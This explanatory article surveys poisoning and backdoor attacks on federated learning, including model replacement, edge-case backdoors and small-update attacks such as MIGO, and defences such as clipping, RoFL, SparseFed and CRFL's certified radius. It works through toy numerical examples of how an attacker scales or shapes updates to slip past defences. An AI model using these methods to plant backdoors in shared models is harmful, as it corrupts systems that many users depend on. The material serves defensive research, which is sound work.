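# Certified robustness of federated learning against poisoning, and attacks that stay within honest variation

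## Federated training, poisoning, and what a robustness certificate promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or *client* (a phone, a hospital, a company), trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, its *update*. The server combines the updates to change the shared *global model* and sends the new version back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google with phones in mind, because what people type on a phone is good training data for a keyboard but is also private. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list deployments including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank. Boutros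 (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, describes the same need in medicine, where patient records sit in many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

The arrangement also lets a dishonest client tamper with training, because the server never receives the training data and so cannot check an update against the data that supposedly produced it. The harm one bad update can do depends on how the server combines updates.

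### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global parameters $w$. Client $k$ starts from $w$, runs some steps of gradient descent on its own $n_k$ training examples, arrives at parameters $w_k$, and sends the update $u_k = w_k - w$. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates, in which clients with more data count for more:

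$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

This is federated averaging, or FedAvg, by far the most common in practice of many *aggregation rules*. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of 14 platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and the table lists no security guarantee for 11 of them.

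Suppose three clients train a toy model with two parameters, currently $w = (1, 2)$. Client A holds 100 examples and sends the update $(0.2, -0.1)$. Client B holds 100 and sends $(0.4, 0.1)$. Client C holds 200 and sends $(0.1, 0.2)$. The clients' shares of the examples give weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, so the weighted average is $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the new global model is $(1.2, 2.1)$.

Suppose an attacker controls A and wants the average to be $(-5, 5)$. B and C together contribute $(0.15, 0.125)$. A subtracts that from the target, divides by its own weight of ¼, and sends $(-20.6, 19.5)$, which makes the average exactly $(-5, 5)$. More generally, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that whenever the server takes a weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result any vector it likes.

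To hit the target exactly, A has to know what B and C will send. But if A ignores them and sends $(-20, 20)$, the average is $(-4.85, 5.125)$, which is close enough for most attacks. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack based on this, called model replacement. The attacker trains its own model, subtracts the current global model, and scales up the difference to cancel the averaging. Once training has nearly converged, the honest updates roughly cancel one another, so the global model approximately becomes the attacker's model.

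The giveaway in the toy example is length. A's vector $(-20.6, 19.5)$ is about 28 units long, and the longest honest update is 0.41.

### What attackers want, and what they can do

In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants the global model to fail on as many inputs as possible. A crude method is to train honestly and then send the negative of the result, multiplied by some factor. If this works, anyone who measures the model's accuracy will notice.

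An attacker who plants a *backdoor* wants the model to behave normally except on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, for which it should give the attacker's answer. In the benchmark suite *BackFed* (2025), the attacker wants a next-word predictor to suggest "delicious" after the trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes". A trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, without anyone editing the picture. A successful backdoor barely changes ordinary test accuracy, so a server that tracks only accuracy cannot detect it.

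An attacker can pursue either aim by either of two methods. In *data poisoning*, it changes the training data on its clients and then trains as prescribed. In *model poisoning*, it sends any update it chooses. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *FLCert* that model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, since an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would yield and send that. Data poisoning cannot produce every update that model poisoning can, because a client that trains as prescribed cannot, for example, multiply the result by twenty before sending it. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor with 8 compromised clients using model replacement, a form of model poisoning, but needed 400 using data poisoning. A proof that covers only data poisoning therefore applies only to the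 weaker attacker.

The usual assumption is that the attacker controls everything on its own clients, including the data, the training procedure and the vector sent, and can change all of these from round to round. It does not control the server or the honest clients. Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a defence that checks updates against the server's own data, distinguishes partial from full knowledge. Partial knowledge covers the malicious clients' data and updates, the loss function and the learning rate. Full knowledge adds every honest client's data and updates and the aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues assume full knowledge, which is sensible for a proof because a defence that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against a less informed one.

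Chen and colleagues argue that it is less realistic to assume that an attacker can read every honest update before sending its own. Honest updates arrive at different times, and an attacker that waits for all of them risks missing the deadline. Random client selection also makes the attack harder. If 10 of 100 clients are chosen each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 of its clients into a given round. Under what they consider realistic conditions, many published attacks became unstable or visibly damaged the model's normal performance.

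These points count most against attacks that need many malicious clients over many rounds, and less against model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one attacker selected in one round and saw 100% accuracy on the backdoor task immediately afterwards. Malicious clients may also be easy to create, since one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones, as the FLCert paper points out.

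### A measurement, a convergence theorem, a certificate

Papers on defences back the word "robust" with quite different kinds of evidence.

The evidence for a defence's robustness is most often a measurement. Researchers run a list of attacks against the defence and report the accuracy that remains. The result applies only to those attacks, datasets and settings. Whether it carries over to a new attack is a guess, and the record so far is not encouraging. Zhang and colleagues, who built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, complain that researchers typically test a defence in isolation against a few attacks. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work up to 2026, finds that studies still differ in datasets, in how they split the data among clients, in attack settings and in metrics, which makes methods hard to compare.

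A *convergence theorem* covers every attack that meets its assumptions. In its typical form it bounds the distance between the global model after $t$ rounds, $w_t$, and the best possible model $w^*$:

$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le c^{\,t}\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + E, \qquad 0 < c < 1 .$$

The first term shrinks toward zero during training, but the error $E$ remains, and the attacker can use all of it. FLTrust has a theorem of this form.

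A robustness guarantee depends on its assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues proposed an aggregation rule called Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. They proved that when $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, Krum's output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small relative to the gradient. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, their formula requires the true gradient to be more than nine times as long as the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the spread may not, so the condition can fail. The FLTrust paper reports an attack designed against Krum that raised a digit classifier's error from 0.10 to 0.90. This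 is consistent with the proof, which covers only cases where its conditions hold.

A convergence theorem does not guarantee the model's answer on a particular input, even when the theorem's assumptions hold. Suppose the toy model is a classifier that answers "yes" when $w \cdot x$ is positive. With $w = (1.2, 2.1)$, the input $x = (2, -1)$ scores 0.3, and shifting the parameters by $0.3/\|x\| \approx 0.134$ in the worst direction changes the answer to "no". The input $(2, 1)$ scores 4.5, so the parameters would have to move by about 2 to change its answer. A theorem guaranteeing that an attack moves the parameters by at most 0.2 would therefore guarantee the answer for $(2, 1)$ but not for $(2, -1)$. In the FLCert paper, Cao and colleagues object that the whole family of robust aggregation rules can bound the change in the parameters but does not guarantee any predicted label. This leaves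 room for backdoors, because the attacker only wants to change the answers on a few inputs and can leave the average loss alone.

A *certificate* closes the gap for one input at a time. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, who work on ordinary centralised training, give a clean definition. Write $g(S, x)$ for the label that a model trained on data $S$ assigns to input $x$, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all corrupted pairs $(S', x')$ within the attacker's reach. The prediction is robust if

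$$g(S', x') = g(S, x) \quad \text{for every } (S', x') \in \mathcal{B}.$$

In the federated case, $\mathcal{B}$ can also contain everything malicious clients might send. The certificate means that no attack in $\mathcal{B}$ changes this label, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

But the certificate does not cover attacks outside $\mathcal{B}$, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. Cao and colleagues, for instance, obtained 81% with FLCert on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000. There is no proof either way for the other 19%, some of which the model misclassifies even without an attack. Many certificates also have a small probability of error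 because the server estimates them by random sampling. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) set that probability to 0.001 in their experiments on CRFL, a defence that clips the global model and adds noise to it.

### Four quantities that papers bound

A proof about "bounded attacks" is of little use unless the reader knows which quantity is bounded. Papers in this literature bound four different quantities, and the server can enforce some of these limits but has to assume the others.

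| Quantity with a limit | Who keeps to the limit | What the attacker may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a training example | The attacker, by assumption | Which examples to change, and how, within the limit |
| Length of an update | The server, which can shorten long updates | The direction of the update |
| Length of the global parameter vector | The server, which can shorten the vector after averaging | Where the model lands within that length |
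| Number of malicious clients | The attacker, by assumption | Everything those clients send |

The change to a training example is the distance between the original example and its poisoned version, such as how many pixels a trigger alters and by how much. Xie and colleagues state their certified radius in terms of this distance. A limit on it is meaningful only if the client trains on the altered examples. Client A in the toy attack trained on nothing, so there is no altered example to measure. Cao and colleagues object to CRFL because a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, and one such client is enough to make the guarantee no longer apply.

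Rose and Oprea split even this kind of limit into four parts: the number of corrupted examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They observe that most certificates give a single number for one of these parts. The number of corrupted examples is particularly easy to misread in a federated setting, because a guarantee against 50 poisoned examples does not cover one malicious client that holds 100.

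CRFL also involves a limit on the global parameter vector, which the server shortens after averaging if it exceeds a set length. This can look like a limit on updates, and it is far weaker when taken alone. The toy model $(1.2, 2.1)$ has length 2.42. So has $(-1.2, -2.1)$, which gives the opposite answer on every input. An attacker who steers the average there passes any limit that the honest model passes. (CRFL does not rely on the clipping alone. The added noise and the assumed limit on the training examples do the rest.)

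A certificate that counts malicious clients doesn't need to limit the size of their changes. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) defines the *certified security level* of a prediction as the number of malicious clients it tolerates when they may tamper with their data and updates in any way. This guarantee relies on an assumption about how many clients an attacker can compromise or fake, which no server can check by inspecting update vectors.

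### Honest clients who look unusual

The remaining difficulty is that honest updates differ, often by a lot. For example, one phone user might be a nurse who nearly always types "nights" after "I'm on", and another might be a commuter who types "the train". Both phones follow the protocol, but training on the nurse's messages makes "nights" more likely after "I'm on" and "the" less likely, while training on the commuter's messages does the opposite.

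The field calls this *heterogeneity*, or non-IID data, after the statistical term for samples that are not independent and identically distributed. McMahan and colleagues explain that if all the training examples were dealt out to clients at random, the loss on any one client's data would on average equal the loss on everybody's. In real federated learning, a client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. They treat this as a defining property of the setting, and it is much of the reason for federating, since a keyboard trained only on typical text would serve the nurse badly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that local datasets are small, so local models overfit and drift apart, and the average is good only because the differences balance out. Proofs like the one for Krum assume that honest updates are all drawn from a single distribution, which excludes this heterogeneity.

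Variation among honest updates makes malicious ones harder to detect. In the toy example, the honest updates of A and C are at right angles to each other, so a server that rejected every update pointing in an odd direction would soon reject honest updates from nurses. An honest resident of Astoria, a neighbourhood in New York, might well type the trigger phrase about pasta. Raj and colleagues describe attackers who deliberately make their updates resemble honest ones.

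A bound on size proves only a limited amount about an attacker who looks like an unusual honest client. Suppose client A reverses its honest update and sends $(-0.2, 0.1)$, which has the same length. Any limit on length that admits A's honest update also admits the reversed one. The global model becomes $(1.1, 2.15)$ instead of $(1.2, 2.1)$, and the score of the input $(2, -1)$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The answer is still "yes", but it changes to "no" if the same shift happens once more and the honest clients do not undo it.

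## Limiting the length of each client's update

Client A's reversed update did little damage in one round because it was no longer than an honest one. In model replacement, a malicious client scales up its update to cancel the effect of averaging. This requires a long update, so the server can defeat the attack by shortening every update that exceeds a set length.

### Clipping against model replacement

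Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how long the attacker's update has to be. In their version of averaging, the server multiplies the sum of the selected clients' updates by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of clients in the whole system and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. An attacker who has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ therefore sends

$$u = \frac{N}{\eta}\,(w^* - w).$$

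The server multiplies the attacker's update by $\eta/N$, which cancels the attacker's scaling by $N/\eta$, so near convergence the new global model is about $w^*$. The factor $N/\eta$ was 100 in both of the paper's main tasks. An attacker who knows neither $N$ nor $\eta$ can raise the factor from round to round and measure how well the backdoor works.

A server that clips chooses a length $C$ and replaces each update $u$ by

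$$\text{clip}(u) = u \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|u\|}\right).$$

Clipping leaves updates shorter than $C$ unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length $C$ without changing their direction. In the toy example, setting $C = 0.6$ does not change the updates from clients B and C, since the longest honest update has length 0.41. A's attack vector $(-20.6, 19.5)$ shrinks to about $(-0.44, 0.41)$, and the global model becomes $(1.04, 2.23)$. It would have been $(-4, 7)$ without clipping and $(1.2, 2.1)$ if A had been honest.

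For a general bound, take a round with $n$ clients of equal weight, $m$ of them malicious. The malicious clients contribute $\frac{1}{n}\sum \text{clip}(u_i)$ to the average, with the sum running over those $m$ clients. Each term has length at most $C$, so by the triangle inequality the whole contribution has length at most

$$\frac{mC}{n}.$$

The attackers reach this maximum by all sending the same vector of length $C$. With $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, they can move the average by $C/10$. A single attacker among the 100 can move it by at most $C/100$, no matter how much it scales up its update.

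This limit is measured against a round in which the malicious clients contribute nothing. If they would otherwise have sent honest updates of length $C$, they can send the exact opposites and shift the average by up to $2mC/n$, or $C/5$ in the example. The limit also assumes equal weights. Neves (2025) points out in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* that under FedAvg's original weighting, malicious clients could gain weight by reporting larger datasets. The limit applies to one round, so small shifts in the same direction can add up over several rounds.

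### Checking a length the server cannot see

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, so some systems hide individual updates from the server. In *secure aggregation*, client $i$ adds a random mask $r_i$ and sends $u_i + r_i$. The clients then help the server recover the sum of the masks, but no single mask, and the server subtracts that sum to obtain $\sum u_i$. The server can no longer see that one update was 28 units long, and it cannot rely on clients to clip their own updates, because a malicious client would skip that step. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview of such protocols, notes that the masking protects privacy but does not make clients prove that their updates are correct.

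*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such a proof. Each client sends cryptographic commitments to the numbers in its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later, and the server can add commitments without opening them. The client attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the server that the committed numbers satisfy a stated limit and reveals nothing else about them. The limit can apply to the update's largest coordinate or to its Euclidean length. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. The server also has to check the masks, because a client that used one mask to hide its update and a different one in the recovery step could change the sum to any value.

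Length gets so much attention largely because a client can prove that its update is short without involving the other clients. Defences that compare updates with one another, or take a median of each coordinate, would need general-purpose secure computation among all the clients, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of this prohibitive. A proof of length doesn't show where the update came from, so a client that never trained on any data can still provide one.

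The defense depends on the choice of the limit $C$. In experiments on handwritten digits, a limit of 0.1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much, while a limit of 10 allowed the backdoor attack to succeed. Honest updates also shrink as the model converges, so a fixed limit lets an attacker send updates that are increasingly large relative to honest ones. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median, which a minority of clients cannot raise arbitrarily by reporting false lengths.

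### Common and rare backdoor inputs

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether clipping stops backdoors. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using digits from 3,383 writers and 30 clients in each round. In every round, one client was malicious and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit. It trained its backdoored model by *projected gradient descent*, pulling the model back to the nearest permitted point whenever training took it too far. The permitted distance was one thirtieth of the limit, so that the update just met the limit after the attacker multiplied it by 30.

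With a limit of 3, the attack failed and accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit shortened few of them. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but it worked much better when the server also added a little random noise. Sun and colleagues had deliberately let honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so honest training kept correcting the model. They warned that an attacker who could plan over several rounds might do better.

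In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proposed *edge-case backdoors*, which target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that hardly ever occur in anyone's data, so honest clients' updates do little to correct the backdoor. Formally, every targeted input $x$ has probability at most some small $p$ under the input distribution. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers collected pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset lacks, and labelled them "truck". For digits, they used 7s from Swedish church records, labelled "1".

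The attacker took part in one round in ten and kept its model within the permitted distance, which was 2 for the plane attack. The backdoor got past clipping and the other defences tested. An attacker that only trained on mislabelled planes, without controlling the length of its update, also got past clipping by adding part of the backdoor with each update. The attack was weaker when honest clients held some of the rare pictures with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. Adding enough noise suppressed the backdoor but lowered overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on Southwest planes by more.

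Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on both common and rare inputs in one set-up and largely explained the disagreement. Without clipping, one malicious client in a single round could plant a backdoor on common inputs, such as reading ordinary 7s as 1s. With clipping, all the single-round attacks they tried failed, including those on rare inputs. When a malicious client took part in every round, backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10% accuracy throughout training, but those on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

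This is because honest clients keep overwriting an error about common inputs, while hardly any honest update affects rare ones. An attacker can also create rare inputs by altering ordinary ones. When Lycklama and colleagues stamped a pixel pattern on ordinary images, the backdoor became much easier to plant, because images with that pattern are rare. They doubt that a limit on length can stop this, since a model that can learn from a few unusual honest clients can learn from a malicious one in the same way.

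Other tests also show that the effect of clipping depends heavily on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping at length 10 cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 90% to 26%, but left three word-prediction backdoors at 60% to 70%. *FTA* (2023) describes a backdoor with a flexible trigger that needs a much shorter update than earlier attacks. On three image datasets, clipping at roughly the average length of the round's updates undermined the earlier attacks but had less effect on the flexible-trigger backdoor.

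### How many clients an attacker can hold

If a backdoor needs hundreds of rounds, the attacker must be selected repeatedly. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that published attacks assume far too many malicious clients, up to 25% of the total. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that is 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about 25 dollars each and break into their software, or take over a huge network of other people's phones without being noticed, and then keep its code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a realistic share of malicious clients in systems of phones is at most 0.1% for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for those who send updates of their own design.

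The results depend heavily on the share of clients that are malicious. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, an attacker was present in every round. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, an attacker is selected about once in 200 rounds. At that share, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping kept the loss of accuracy to 1% or less on all three of their datasets, against the best attacks they knew of, including new ones of their own. In most settings, this still held with 1% of clients malicious. Clipping did about as well as rules with convergence proofs and takes far less computation. But in one longer test, with 0.1% of clients malicious over 5,000 rounds, clipping lost up to 5% accuracy while two more elaborate rules lost none.

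This answers only part of Wang and colleagues' case. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor on pictures of one airline's planes would hardly show up in their measurements. The realistic shares are estimates drawn from surveys and conversations with practitioners, and they explicitly assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. If one computer can pose as thousands of phones, the price per phone no longer matters. Even at 25 dollars per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost 2.5 million dollars, plus the cost of the engineers, which is a small sum for a government though a very large one for a vandal.

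Lycklama and colleagues apply the same reasoning to backdoors. An attacker will probably be selected at least once, but clipping removes the effect it could have in that one round. They estimate that being selected round after round would require controlling more than 1% of all clients, which is hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

More recent work has narrowed the gap between the two positions but not closed it. Neves designed an attack called MIGO to test whether small, inconspicuous updates could plant backdoors despite newer defences. The attacker starts late in training, when honest updates have become small. It trains on a mixture of correct and mislabelled examples, keeps its model within a set distance of the global model, and moves it closer still before sending it. The backdoors exceeded 90% accuracy, and MIGO got past ten defences. Neves reports that 0.1% of clients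 can be enough if the attacker persists for enough rounds. That is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for an attacker who controls the update itself, but far below the 25% used in earlier literature.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) agrees with sceptics of single-round attacks, describing model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. This criticism does not rule out an attacker who targets rare inputs over many rounds.

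### SparseFed: clipping and keeping the largest coordinates

Clipping leaves the attacker free to choose the direction of its update. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) restricts the direction too. The clients' updates are clipped and averaged as before, but the server applies only part of the result. It adds the average to a running memory, picks the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values in that memory, updates the global model in those coordinates alone, and resets them to zero in the memory. The remaining values stay in the memory and may be applied in a later round if they are then among the $k$ largest.

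The idea is that a backdoor usually needs changes in coordinates that honest clients are not changing. To get those changes into the top $k$, the attacker must make them large, and clipping limits their size.

Panda and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated clients, 100 of them selected per round and 2% malicious. Each client held images from a single class, so the honest updates differed widely. The attackers all sent the same update and tried to teach the model wrong labels for 500 chosen test images. The table gives the share of those labels that the model learned and the distance between the final model and one trained without an attack. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images. The tests combined clipping with two other defenses, trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate before averaging, and Bulyan, which discards outlying updates.

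| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack accuracy | CIFAR-10: distance (thousands) | Fashion-MNIST: attack accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: distance (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 73 | 100% | 40 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 64 | 100% | 41 |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 68 | 100% | 39 |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 31 | 2.2% | 16 |

Clipping at length 5 had no visible effect here, in contrast to the more reassuring results above, although 2% is a large share by Shejwalkar and colleagues' standards. SparseFed did far better, but it reduced accuracy, especially at small $k$. Without any attack, test accuracy was 88% with clipping alone, 87% with SparseFed at $k = 50{,}000$, and about 80% at $k = 1{,}000$.

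The accompanying theorem bounds the distance between the poisoned model and the clean one. Write $e_t$ for that distance after round $t$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates, and take a learning rate of 1. An attack in an early round makes the two models differ, honest clients then compute different updates on them, and the gap can grow. The theorem assumes a constant $c$ such that no coordinate of the honest update changes by more than $c\,e_{t-1}$ when the model moves by $e_{t-1}$. Since each of the two models changes in only $k$ coordinates per round, at most $2k$ coordinates are involved, and

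$$e_t \le (1 + 2kc)\,e_{t-1} + \rho + 2\gamma .$$

Here $\rho$ is the most that the attackers can add to the average in one round, and $\gamma$ limits the difference between the full update and the part that the server applies. Repeating the step for $T$ rounds gives

$$e_T \le T\,(1 + 2kc)^T(\rho + 2\gamma).$$

SparseFed improves the guarantee in that selecting coordinates replaces the total number of parameters $d$ with $2k$, although it also adds the $\gamma$ term.

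The bound is much too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. Panda and colleagues derive $c = 1/4$ for a single-layer network. With $k = 1{,}000$ and only ten rounds, $(1 + 2kc)^T$ is $501^{10}$, or about $10^{27}$. If $k$ included all seven million parameters of their CIFAR-10 model, it would be about $10^{62}$. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and use it mainly as a reason to expect that changing fewer coordinates will make the model more robust.

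They also mix two measures of length. They set $\rho$ equal to the malicious share of clients times the clipping length. Clipping limits the Euclidean length, but the theorem requires a limit on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For a vector with seven million coordinates, that sum can be about 2,600 times the Euclidean length.

### Why a small distance can still change an answer

Even a tight bound on a model's distance from the clean model would not determine its predictions, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. In the table, Bulyan's CIFAR-10 model was farther from the clean model than trimmed mean's was, yet it had learned fewer of the attacker's labels. On Fashion-MNIST, three defences with distances of about 40,000 failed completely, while on CIFAR-10 two defences with distances above 60,000 blocked more than half of the attack.

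The toy classifier shows this. Suppose that $(2, 1)$, which the honest model scores at 4.5, is a common input and $(2, -1)$, which it scores at 0.3, is a rare one. Now A sends $(-0.12, 0.54)$. This vector has length 0.55, so the limit of 0.6 leaves it unchanged, and the global model becomes $(1.12, 2.26)$. The rare input now scores $-0.02$, which changes its answer to "no". The parameters moved by only 0.18, at right angles to the common input, so that input still scores exactly 4.5 and a server that tests the model on common inputs finds no change.

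Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks with several layers. Suppose that a change of size less than $\varepsilon$ to each rare input would be enough to make the model give the attacker's label. Then, under their conditions, the attacker can get the same labels on the *unchanged* inputs by altering the weights $W$ of one layer to some $W'$ with

$$\|W - W'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{q}}{\sigma},$$

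where $q$ is the number of rare inputs and $\sigma$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer (it is the smallest singular value of the matrix of their activations). The altered weights have no effect on the common examples, just as in the toy case. The proof requires the activations of all the examples, common and rare, to be linearly independent, so the layer must receive at least as many numbers as there are examples. That is a strong condition for a large dataset. Still, image classifiers are known to be sensitive to tiny changes in their inputs, and where the condition holds, the theorem turns that sensitivity into a backdoor that is close to the clean model.

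A simple division gives how far the toy classifier's parameters can move before an answer changes. Deep networks usually have no such formula. Methods like CRFL add noise to the model to obtain one, and Panda and colleagues treat their defence as complementary to these methods.

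## CRFL: a certified radius from clipping and noise

The toy classifier's exact margin came from a formula for its score, but CRFL, the defence by Xie and colleagues, finds a margin without one. The server makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, and takes a vote over their predictions. A small shift in the original model hardly changes the noisy copies as a group, so it cannot overturn a clear vote.

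If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter of the toy model $(1.2, 2.1)$, about 91% of the noisy copies answer "yes" on the rare input $(2, -1)$. Given only that share, CRFL guarantees that the majority answer stays "yes" as long as the parameters move by less than 0.106, which is close to the exact limit of 0.134. On the common input $(2, 1)$, practically every copy answers "yes", but a vote among 1,000 copies certifies a shift of only 0.123, although the answer would stay the same under a shift of 2. With 1,000 copies, the certified shift is never more than about 1.23 times the standard deviation of the noise.

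To use this as a defence against poisoning, Xie and colleagues also had to show that a limited change in the training data causes only a limited change in the model.

### Training and voting

In each round the clients train and the server averages their updates, as in FedAvg. The server then clips the whole parameter vector, rather than the individual updates, to a maximum length $\rho_t$. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model out for the next round. In the last round it clips but adds no noise. Xie and colleagues increase $\rho_t$ during training so that the model has room to learn. On MNIST they set it to $2 + 0.1t$, so it is 3 in round 10, when their attack takes place.

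The server makes 1,000 copies of the final model and adds fresh noise to each. To classify an input, it counts the labels the copies give, using the same noisy copies for every input. This is a form of *randomized smoothing*, which normally adds noise to the input to protect against attackers who alter inputs at test time. Xie and colleagues describe their work as the first to smooth the model's parameters instead.

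A thousand copies only estimate the true shares of the vote. The server therefore lowers the winner's share and raises the runner-up's by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ the permitted probability of error. With 1,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this correction is 0.059. Even a unanimous vote therefore counts only as 0.941 against 0.059. If the corrected winner does not beat the corrected runner-up, the server abstains.

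### The attack that the certificate covers

The certificate compares the actual training run, which may have been poisoned, with a hypothetical clean run. In the attack that Xie and colleagues analyse, $R$ malicious clients act together in a single round. Each alters a fixed share of the examples in its training batches, trains as prescribed, and multiplies its update by a scale factor, as in model replacement. In every other round, they train honestly on clean data.

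If the change to each altered example is smaller than the certified radius, the final models from the clean and poisoned runs give the same majority answer on the input in question. This holds even if the input carries the trigger, so the poisoned model gives the same answer as the clean model, whose training data did not link the trigger to the attacker's label.

### How far the poisoned round moves the model

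The two runs start the attack round with the same global model, so they differ only in what the malicious clients do next. Xie and colleagues assume that changing a training example by a length $\delta$ changes its gradient by at most $L\delta$, for some constant $L$. If a malicious client alters a share $q$ of its batch, the gradient for the whole batch changes by at most $qL\delta$.

The client then takes $\tau$ training steps with learning rate $\lambda$, and the difference builds up from step to step. For a smooth, convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the proof shows that it grows no faster than in proportion to the number of steps, reaching at most $2\lambda\tau qL\delta$. The client multiplies its update by its scale factor $s$, and the server gives it a weight $a$ in the average. With one attacker, the global models of the two runs therefore end the round at most

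$$2\,a\,s\,\tau\,\lambda\,q\,L\,\delta$$

apart. Clipping both models to the same length cannot move them further apart.

The MNIST experiment has 20 clients, so $a = 1/20$ if all have equal weight. One attacker alters 5 of every 100 examples, takes 30 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and scales its update by 10. If the global model's permitted length is 3, Xie and colleagues' formula for logistic regression gives $L = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$. Their trigger has length 0.1, so the batch gradient changes by at most 0.021, the attacker's local model by at most 0.0012, and the global model by at most 0.0006, compared with its permitted length of 3.

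### Why later rounds cannot make it worse

The server adds noise, so the next step is to compare the two distributions of noisy models. Xie and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as their samples become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussians with means a distance $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a shift of 0.0006, it is at most 0.0019.

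In each round after the attack, the same clients train on the same clean data in both runs, and the server clips and adds noise in the same way. Anyone who could tell the two runs apart after such a round could have told them apart before it by simulating the round, so the divergence cannot increase. This is the *data-processing inequality*.

The proof also limits how much of the divergence survives each round. Two models clipped to length $\rho$ lie at most $2\rho$ apart, and the noise blurs even that distance to some extent. This lets Xie and colleagues multiply the divergence in every later round by

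$$2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The factor is always less than 1, though it may be extremely close to it.

### When a vote survives

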